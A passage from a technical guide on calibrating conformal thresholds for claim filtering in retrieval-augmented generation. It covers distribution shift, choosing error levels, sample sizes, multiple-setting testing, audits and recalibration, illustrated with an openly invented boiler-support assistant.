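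When the calibration and live queries cover different subjects, they barely overlap, so the exact theory of density ratios is of little use. The improvement shows that the method can still work then, at least on average. But some pairs still missed the target, and an operator with one new domain and no labels cannot tell whether the method will miss it there too. Lin and colleagues have not tested the method on free-text answers, which they say would require new scores and new ways of evaluating it.

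### Calibrating on the nearest neighbours

A system can compute a threshold for each query from the most similar calibration cases, instead of using one threshold per domain. Ulmer, Zerva and Martins (2024) do this for single tokens in *Non-Exchangeable Conformal Language Generation with Nearest Neighbors*. Before the model generates each token, they compare its internal state with stored states from calibration texts and retrieve the 100 nearest. A neighbour at distance D gets the weight exp(−D²/T), where T controls how fast the weight falls with distance. The weighted quantile then determines which tokens the model may choose from.

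The neighbours' total weight can be small. As with fixed weights, the new case counts as 1, so a 90% target requires neighbours with a total weight of at least 9. If they are all too far away to reach that total, the threshold is infinite. A claim filter would then withhold the answer to a query unlike anything in the calibration set, which is the right response to a heat-pump question.

With a 90% target, Ulmer and colleagues measured coverage of 82.5% to 91.3% in translation and 93.5% to 96.9% in ordinary text. The translation sets were still large, at 16% to 38% of the vocabulary, but an earlier conformal method's sets contained 94% or more. When they added noise to the model's internal states to imitate a shift, the sets grew and coverage stayed close to the target.

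"Non-Exchangeable Conformal Language Generation with Nearest Neighbors" cannot calculate how much coverage its method may lose, and it notes that weights based on distance break the original proof's assumption that weights are fixed. Its experiments test whether a set contains the next token of a reference text, not whether a claim is supported. For RAG, the neighbours would have to be whole queries with labelled answers, and few operators have 100 labelled answers close to any one rare subject.

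### When support itself changes

Corrections that use only inputs cannot account for concept shift. Suppose the manufacturer lowers the recommended pressure from 1.5 to 1.2 bar, but the index still contains the old page. The customers' questions, the assistant's answers and the scores all stay the same. Every density ratio is therefore 1, and the weighted threshold equals the old one. If 8% of answers confidently repeat the outdated value, coverage falls from 90% to about 83%, and unlabelled data cannot reveal the drop.

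The operator can detect this change only from new labels. Adaptive conformal inference responds to them directly, and time-based weights respond if the operator keeps adding recent labelled cases. A worst-case threshold can account for the change without new labels, but only if the operator allowed for a large enough shift beforehand.

| Method | Shift allowed | Information needed | What it guarantees | What defeats it |
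|---|---|---|---|---|
| No correction | Any | None | At least 1−α minus the distance between old and new scores | A large change in the scores |
| Fixed weights | Any, but most useful for gradual change | Labelled cases, some known to be more relevant | At least 1−α minus a weighted average distance | Live queries unlike all labelled cases |
| Worst-case threshold | Any, up to a chosen size | A limit on the shift | 1−α, apart from a term of order 1/n | A shift above the limit |
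| Density-ratio weighting | Covariate shift | The density ratio, or enough live queries to estimate it | 1−α under the new mix, if the ratio is exact | Concept shift, missing kinds of query, poor estimates |
| Adaptive conformal inference | Any | A label after each answer | A long-run error rate of at most about α | Missing or wrong labels |
| CoFact | Covariate shift that changes over time | A stream of unlabelled live queries | A long-run error rate close to α, with unknown constants | Concept shift, missing kinds of query, a ratio that does not fit the model |
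| Domain-shift-aware weighting | A new domain where similar queries have similar scores | A batch of unlabelled live queries | At least 1−α minus an unknown distance | Similar embeddings with different error rates |
| Nearest-neighbour weighting | Local differences between queries | Many labelled cases close to each live query | No computable level | Too few close neighbours, or neighbours with different error rates |

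## Setting thresholds in practice

Practical advice on conformal thresholds comes mostly from benchmark experiments and pre-deployment studies. Published accounts of a conformal filter running in a live RAG system are hard to find, so this section uses the boiler assistant as an example. Nine in ten of its queries are about current models and the rest are about discontinued ones. Its operator wants to filter claims. The costs and test results are invented, but the statistical calculations apply to any system.

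### Naming the promise

The operator first defines what to guarantee, which here is that the current manual for the product model in question supports every claim the customer sees. A claim supported only by another model's manual therefore counts as a failure. The guarantee covers whether the manual supports the claims, not whether they are true.

The promise also concerns answers, not the passages behind them. Jenkins and Cardei recommend reporting evidence coverage separately from the accuracy of verdicts.

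Withholding an answer satisfies the guarantee, since the customer sees no unsupported claims, but the operator still needs a rule for what to show instead. In this example, the customer gets a link to the manual and the support line's number. The operator also has a language model check whether the filtered text still answers the question, and withholds the text if it doesn't. This spares customers incomplete instructions, and it can't break the guarantee because removing claims never adds an unsupported one.

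### Choosing the error level

The right α depends on how harmful an error is compared with a lost answer. The operator knows roughly how many errors to expect, because α sets that number, but not how many useful answers the filter would remove at each α.

To measure how many answers filtering loses, the operator labels 500 past queries, repeatedly splits them in half, calibrates on one half and counts lost answers in the other. An answer is lost if it answered the question before filtering but not afterwards. The table gives results per 1,000 queries, and its last column compares each row with the one above.

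| Error level | Answers with an unsupported claim | Lost answers | Extra lost answers per error avoided |
|---|---|---|---|
| No filter | 360 | 0 | – |
| 0.20 | 200 | 120 | 0.75 |
| 0.10 | 100 | 300 | 1.8 |
| 0.05 | 50 | 520 | 4.4 |
| 0.02 | 20 | 850 | 11 |

Suppose a lost answer costs £10, the price of a support call, and an answer with an unsupported claim costs £30 on average, because some such answers lead to needless visits by an engineer. Avoiding one error is then worth three lost answers. Lowering α from 0.20 to 0.10 loses 1.8 answers per error avoided, but lowering it further to 0.05 loses 4.4, so the operator chooses α = 0.10. If an error cost £80, 0.05 would be better.

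Nobody can say exactly how much worse an error is than a lost answer, so it helps to start from a level and work out which ratios would justify it. In this example, 0.10 is the best of the listed levels whenever an error is between 1.8 and 4.4 times as bad as a lost answer. Zwart (2026), in *Conformal Tradeoffs*, calls this kind of calculation inverse pricing. *Learning Conformal Abstention Policies for Adaptive Risk Management* (2025) uses reinforcement learning to find conformal levels that give a low total of the error rate, the weighted average size of the answer set and the weighted abstention rate, but someone still has to choose the two weights.

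Average loss is a poor guide when a few errors are much worse than the rest. A wrong instruction about a gas valve could injure someone, so the operator sends questions about gas leaks straight to the support line.

The operator also uses the 500 tuning queries to choose the score, the prompts and the number of passages, and then freezes everything. None of these queries enters the calibration set. Every case used to fit the model is one fewer for setting the threshold, a trade-off that *On Optimal Data Splitting for Split Conformal Prediction* (2026) analyses for numerical predictions.

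### How many cases to label

A finite threshold at error level α requires at least 1/α − 1 calibration cases, which is 9 for an error level of 10%, 19 for 5%, and 99 for 1%. With exactly that many cases, the threshold is the highest calibration score.

With more calibration cases, the long-run coverage of τ depends less on which cases were drawn. If the cases are independent draws from one distribution and no scores tie, this coverage follows a Beta(k, n+1−k) distribution across calibration sets.

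*Conformal Prediction Sets Quantify Information Gain* (2026) gives the short proof. Let F(t) be the probability that a new answer's score is at most t, so that the coverage of τ is F(τ). Applying F to the n calibration scores turns them into n independent numbers spread uniformly between 0 and 1. F(τ) is the k-th smallest of these, and the k-th smallest of n uniform numbers has a Beta(k, n+1−k) distribution. Its mean is k/(n+1), as in the ranking argument, and its variance is

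k(n+1−k) / ((n+1)²(n+2)).

With a claim filter, many calibration scores tie at minus infinity. These ties can only raise coverage, so the Beta distribution gives a conservative estimate of it.

| Calibration cases | Target | k | Average coverage | Range for 90% of calibration sets | Chance of coverage below target |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30 | 95% | 30 | 96.8% | 90.5% to 99.8% | 21% |
| 100 | 90% | 91 | 90.1% | 84.8% to 94.5% | 45% |
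| 1,000 | 90% | 901 | 90.0% | 88.4% to 91.5% | 48% |

The first row describes the calibration sets that Rehman and Yeh used for their strictest target. It looks safest in the last column only because of rounding. *Reliable Statistical Guarantees for Conformal Predictors with Small Datasets* (2025) shows that average coverage exceeds the target only when (n+1)(1−α) is not a whole number. Here that value is 29.45, which rounds up to 30 and adds 1.8 percentage points to average coverage. With 30 cases, raising the target from 90% to 95% moves the threshold from the third-highest score to the highest.

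Nearly half of all calibration sets with 1,000 cases still give coverage below the 90% target, but only about 2% give less than 88%. About 100 cases are enough to keep coverage within 5 percentage points of the target for nine calibration sets in ten. Keeping it within 2 points takes about 600 cases, and within 1 point about 2,500.

These figures require independent cases. *Conformal Prediction via Transported Beta Laws* (2026) points out that coverage need not follow the Beta distribution if the cases depend on one another or if live queries are distributed differently from the calibration cases. Ten customers asking about the same fault after a power cut add less information than ten unrelated queries. The operator therefore samples over a whole year and takes at most one query per customer.

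### Demanding 95% confidence

An operator with only one calibration set may want a stronger guarantee than average coverage across calibration sets. A stricter k can ensure that coverage is at least 1−α for 95% of calibration sets.

Coverage falls below 1−α only if at least k of the n calibration scores lie below the score that a share 1−α of all answers stay under. The number of scores below that point follows a binomial distribution, so the operator takes the smallest k for which

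P(Binomial(n, 1−α) ≥ k) ≤ δ,

with δ = 0.05 for 95% confidence. Even the highest score, k = n, satisfies this only if (1−α)ⁿ ≤ δ. That takes at least 29 cases for a 90% target, 59 for 95% and 299 for 99%. With 30 cases and a 95% target, no finite threshold is strict enough.

Average coverage exceeds the target by less as the calibration set grows. For a 90% target, 100 calibration cases require the 96th score instead of the 91st, which raises average coverage to 95.0%. With 1,000 cases, the threshold moves from the 901st score to the 916th, and average coverage rises only to 91.5%.

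Zwart tested this correction in simulations with 100 calibration cases, a 90% target and δ = 0.10, measuring coverage over the next 100 cases. The ordinary threshold missed the target 40.8% of the time and the corrected one 9.6%. A cruder correction, based on a general inequality, was far stricter than necessary, missing the target only 0.04% of the time. On data about toxic chemicals, where some classes had few cases, prediction sets contained 1.41 labels on average without a correction, 1.54 with Zwart's and 1.78 with the cruder one.

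Duchi (2025), in *A Few Observations on Sample-Conditional Coverage in Conformal Prediction*, proves coverage bounds that can be computed without Beta tables. If the threshold is the 1−α quantile of the calibration scores, coverage is at least 1−α−γ with probability at least 1 − exp(−2nγ²). With 1,000 cases, a 90% target and 95% confidence, γ is 0.039, which guarantees 86.1% coverage. A sharper bound in the paper gives 87.2%, and the exact Beta calculation gives about 88.4%. The bounds are useful for showing that the uncertainty shrinks with √(α(1−α)/n), so halving it takes four times as many labels.

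### Trying several settings

These calculations assume that the operator uses the calibration set only once. Suppose someone tries ten equally good scores on the same 100 cases, computes a 90% threshold for each, and keeps the score that retains the most claims. Its threshold is probably too low by chance, so the 90% guarantee no longer holds. If the ten thresholds varied independently, the most permissive would have an average coverage of about 85%. Real scores tend to make similar mistakes on the same answers, so the loss of coverage would usually be smaller.

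Changing the level after seeing the results has a similar effect. An operator who finds too many empty answers at 90% and tries 89%, 88% and so on will tend to stop at a level where the calibration set happens to give a loose threshold.

The simplest fix is to make every choice on the tuning queries, then compute one threshold on unused cases. When labels are too scarce for that, *Learn then Test* (Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues, 2021) shows how to compare many settings on one calibration set.

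1. List the candidate settings in advance. Each can combine a score, a threshold and any other option.
2. For each setting, assume that its true error rate is above α, and compute the probability of seeing as few errors as the calibration set contains if the rate were exactly α. With e errors in n cases, this p-value is P(Binomial(n, α) ≤ e).
3. Certify the settings whose p-values are small enough, using a correction that keeps the chance of certifying any bad setting at or below δ. The Bonferroni correction requires each p-value to be at most δ/N, where N is the number of settings.
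4. Choose any certified setting, for example the one that keeps the most claims. If there is none, don't deploy the filter.

The same data can be used to choose the best certified setting because the correction covers all of them together. With probability at least 1−δ, every certified setting, including the one chosen, has an error rate of at most α. The method requires independent cases, but it works even if the error rate sometimes rises as the threshold gets stricter.

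Testing several settings may require only a modestly stricter error limit. With 1,000 cases, α = 0.10 and δ = 0.05, a single setting passes with up to 84 errors. If the operator compares three scores at four thresholds each, the Bonferroni correction lowers the limit to 75 errors for each of the 12 settings.

With hundreds of settings, the Bonferroni correction becomes needlessly strict, because neighbouring thresholds make nearly the same decisions. Angelopoulos and colleagues also describe sequential graphical testing, which first divides all of δ among a few promising settings. When a setting passes its test, the method moves that setting's share of δ to its neighbours.

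*BalanceRAG* (Jia, Ye and colleagues, 2026) applies this to a system that first answers without retrieval, tries again with retrieval if it is too uncertain, and abstains if it still is. Candidate values for the two uncertainty thresholds form a grid of pairs. *BalanceRAG* uses 40% of the calibration cases to find a promising starting pair and the rest for the formal tests, then chooses the certified pair that answers the most questions. The target is a limit on the error rate among answers given, with δ = 0.10. On TriviaQA, the measured error rate exceeded the target in fewer than 10% of random splits for both models examined in this way.

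Setting the thresholds together helped most where the model already knew many answers. With Llama 3.2 3B and an 11% error limit on TriviaQA, the system with jointly set thresholds gave 1,643 correct answers, compared with 1,390 for a calibrated system that always used retrieval. On Natural Questions with a 15% limit, the system that always used retrieval did better, with 489 correct answers compared with 447.

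Jia and colleagues can also limit how often the system retrieves. They then compute one p-value for errors and one for retrieval for each pair of thresholds, and the larger p-value has to pass. With Qwen2.5-7B, a 20% limit reduced retrieval from 36% of questions to 17%, while correct answers fell only from 2,738 to 2,692. The boiler assistant should always consult the manuals, but its operator could use the same method to set a passage cut-off and a claim threshold together.

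### Sampling and calibrating the tail

A random sample of 1,000 queries would include only about 100 on discontinued models. The operator instead sorts past queries by model number, which takes little effort, then draws 600 at random from those about current models and 400 from those about discontinued ones. Only these 1,000 need labels. The draw within each group must be random, because a threshold set on queries picked for being interesting or difficult would not represent the group as a whole.

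Each group gets its own threshold. To be 95% confident that both thresholds meet the 90% target, the operator splits δ = 0.05 equally, with 0.025 for each group. The binomial rule then selects the 555th of the 600 scores for current models and the 372nd of the 400 for discontinued ones, where the ordinary rule would select the 541st and the 361st. In the example, this raises the threshold from 0.64 to 0.67 for current models and from 0.88 to 0.90 for discontinued ones.

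This kind of confidence is one reason to prefer separate thresholds to conditional conformal prediction when there are enough labels. Conditional conformal prediction refits with each new query, and Duchi notes that methods that do this cannot offer the same confidence for a particular calibration set.

Operators who need a single threshold, perhaps because their software allows only one, must undo the oversampling of discontinued models by weighting the cases. Current models make up 90% of live queries but 60% of the sample, so each case about a current model gets a weight of 0.90/0.60 = 1.5. Each case about a discontinued model gets 0.10/0.40 = 0.25. The threshold is the score below which 90% of the total weight lies. Without the weights, the threshold would suit a mix with 40% discontinued models and remove too much from most answers. The weighted sample carries about as much information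 as 727 unweighted cases.

These weights are more reliable than density ratios estimated with a classifier, because the operator chose the sampling rates and only has to know the mix of live queries. *Sharp training-conditional coverage for conformal prediction under covariate shift* (2026) analyses this form of the weighted threshold, which leaves out the new query's weight and so stays the same for every query. The version by Tibshirani and colleagues includes that weight and is at least as strict.

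Even 400 cases become few when the operator divides them further. Suppose that 320 concern gas boilers, 65 oil boilers and 15 a range from the 1980s. The 320 gas cases are plenty. The 65 oil cases allow a high-confidence threshold at 90%, but only two scores can lie above it. For the old range, the highest of the 15 scores gives average coverage of 93.8%, with a 21% chance that coverage is below 90%. The operator has three options:

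- Pool the old range with oil boilers. The promise then covers the combined group, and the old range may do worse than average within it.
- State a lower level. With 15 cases, the highest score supports a claim of at least 81.9% coverage at 95% confidence. Cherian and colleagues lower the stated level for each query instead, which takes much more calibration data.
- Send every query about the old range to the support line until more labels are available.

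The support line is probably the best choice, because these queries are few and the staff know the old boilers. The same rule applies to any query whose model number the system can't identify. The operator should make this decision before anyone looks at the calibration scores, or the grouping becomes another setting tuned on the calibration set.

### Auditing live answers

The calibration set can't show whether the threshold works. With 1,000 cases, no ties and k = 901, exactly 99 calibration answers fail at the threshold, so the measured error rate is 9.9% however the filter performs on new queries. Zwart therefore recommends fixing the threshold first and measuring its performance on separate labelled cases. The number of errors in those cases follows a binomial distribution, which gives exact confidence limits.

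Before launch, the operator has people check 200 new answers from each group. Weighting the groups 90 to 10 gives the overall figures.

| | Current models | Discontinued models | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| At least one unsupported claim shown | 7.5% | 6.5% | 7.4% |
| Non-empty answers | 82% | 47% | 78.5% |
| Unsupported claim shown, share of non-empty answers | 9.1% | 13.8% | 9.4% |
| Answers that still resolve the question | 66% | 26% | 62% |

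Both groups are within the 10% limit when errors are counted over all queries, but customers with discontinued boilers see an unsupported claim in about one of every seven answers. If that is too many, the operator needs a guarantee on the error rate among the answers given, and a stricter threshold to meet it.

Live audits follow the same design and must include withheld answers, because the guarantee covers all queries. To find where the system falls short, the reviewer reads the unfiltered draft of each withheld answer and looks for the answer in the manuals. If the draft was right, the filter was too strict or the scoring was poor. If the manuals contain the answer but the draft doesn't, the retriever or the generator failed.

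The size of the audit depends on how small a problem it should detect. The table assumes a 10% error limit and an alarm that goes off no more than 5% of the time when the true error rate is exactly 10%.

| Answers audited | Errors that trigger an alarm | Chance of an alarm if the true rate is 15% | Chance if it is 20% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 16 or more | 43% | 87% |
| 200 | 28 or more | 68% | 99% |
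| 400 | 51 or more | 91% | Over 99% |

The operator audits 200 answers per group each quarter. That will almost certainly catch a rise in the error rate to 20% but will miss a rise to 15% about a third of the time. To show with 95% confidence that the error rate is below 10%, an audit of 200 can contain at most 12 errors. A count from 13 to 27 raises no alarm, but it doesn't show that the promise holds either.

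Repeated audits produce false alarms. If the true rate were exactly 10% in both groups, there would be about a 30% chance of at least one false alarm in a year of eight audits. After an alarm, the operator therefore tightens the threshold as a precaution and audits another 200 answers before deciding whether to recalibrate.

### When to recalibrate

*ConformalGuard* (2026), a pre-deployment study of language models that classify emails, recommends freezing the whole scoring system, calibrating it on fresh examples, and recalibrating after any change to the model or prompt. It also advises rejecting a scorer that can't meet the target and remain useful, instead of relaxing the target. With GPT-4o, a strict limit on false alarms made the classifier miss too many of the emails it should have caught. Averaging three runs, which gives finer scores, raised the share it caught to 73%.

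Jia and colleagues likewise advise updating thresholds when the queries, the documents or the model change substantially. Experiments by Doula and Mühlhäuser showed that changes in temperature or numerical precision are also reasons to update them.

Some changes take less work than others:

| Change | What the operator must redo |
|---|---|
| Scoring model | Scores only, because the old labels still apply |
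| Claim splitter | Claims, labels and scores for the old answers |
| Generator, prompt or temperature | Answers, claims, labels and scores |
| Retriever or document collection | Retrieval for every calibration query, then everything else for cases whose passages or correct answers changed |
| Labelling standard | Labels |
| Share of queries about discontinued models | Nothing, if each group has its own threshold and behaves as before |

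The threshold itself needs recomputing after every change except the last.

To detect changes, the operator gives each component a fixed version number and stores all the version numbers with every answer. The components include the embedding model, the document index, the generator with its precision and temperature settings, all prompts, the claim splitter, the scoring model and the rule for assigning groups. Before releasing a new version to customers, the operator runs it on calibration queries and sets a threshold specific to that version.

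Models hosted by another company are harder to control because the host may change them without notice. Running the same 50 queries every week and comparing the outputs and scores with earlier results can expose such a change. If the host switches between a few known configurations, the operator can calibrate a threshold for each and always use the strictest. Doula and Mühlhäuser prove that the guarantee then holds under every configuration on the list, although the strictest threshold removes more output than necessary under most of them.

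A clear change in the non-empty rate, a shift in the scores within a group, or a rise in queries with unknown model numbers is also a reason for an extra audit, even though it doesn't show that coverage has fallen. None of these signs would reveal an outdated pressure value that the assistant repeats with its usual confidence. The operator therefore links each calibration case to the manual pages it relies on and relabels the case when a page changes.

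Audited answers can be added to the next calibration set if they come from the current version of the system. They are then no longer an independent check on the new threshold, so it needs a new audit.

### Figures to report

A report on a deployed filter should give the performance figures for each group as well as overall:

- the promised event in words, including the meaning of "supported" and the treatment of withheld answers
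- the error level α, and whether the promise holds on average over calibration sets or with a stated confidence
- the number, source and dates of the calibration queries, and the sampling rate for each group
- who or what labelled the claims, and how often a second person agreed
- the rank k and the threshold τ
- the number of settings compared on the calibration set, and the correction used
- the share of all queries with an unsupported claim in the answer, with its confidence limits
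- the non-empty rate
- the share of non-empty answers with an unsupported claim
- the share of queries whose answer is sufficient, before and after filtering
- the share of supported claims that the filter removes
- the share of queries that fall outside every calibrated group
- the version of every component, including temperature and numerical precision
- the dates of the last calibration and the last audit, with the number of answers audited
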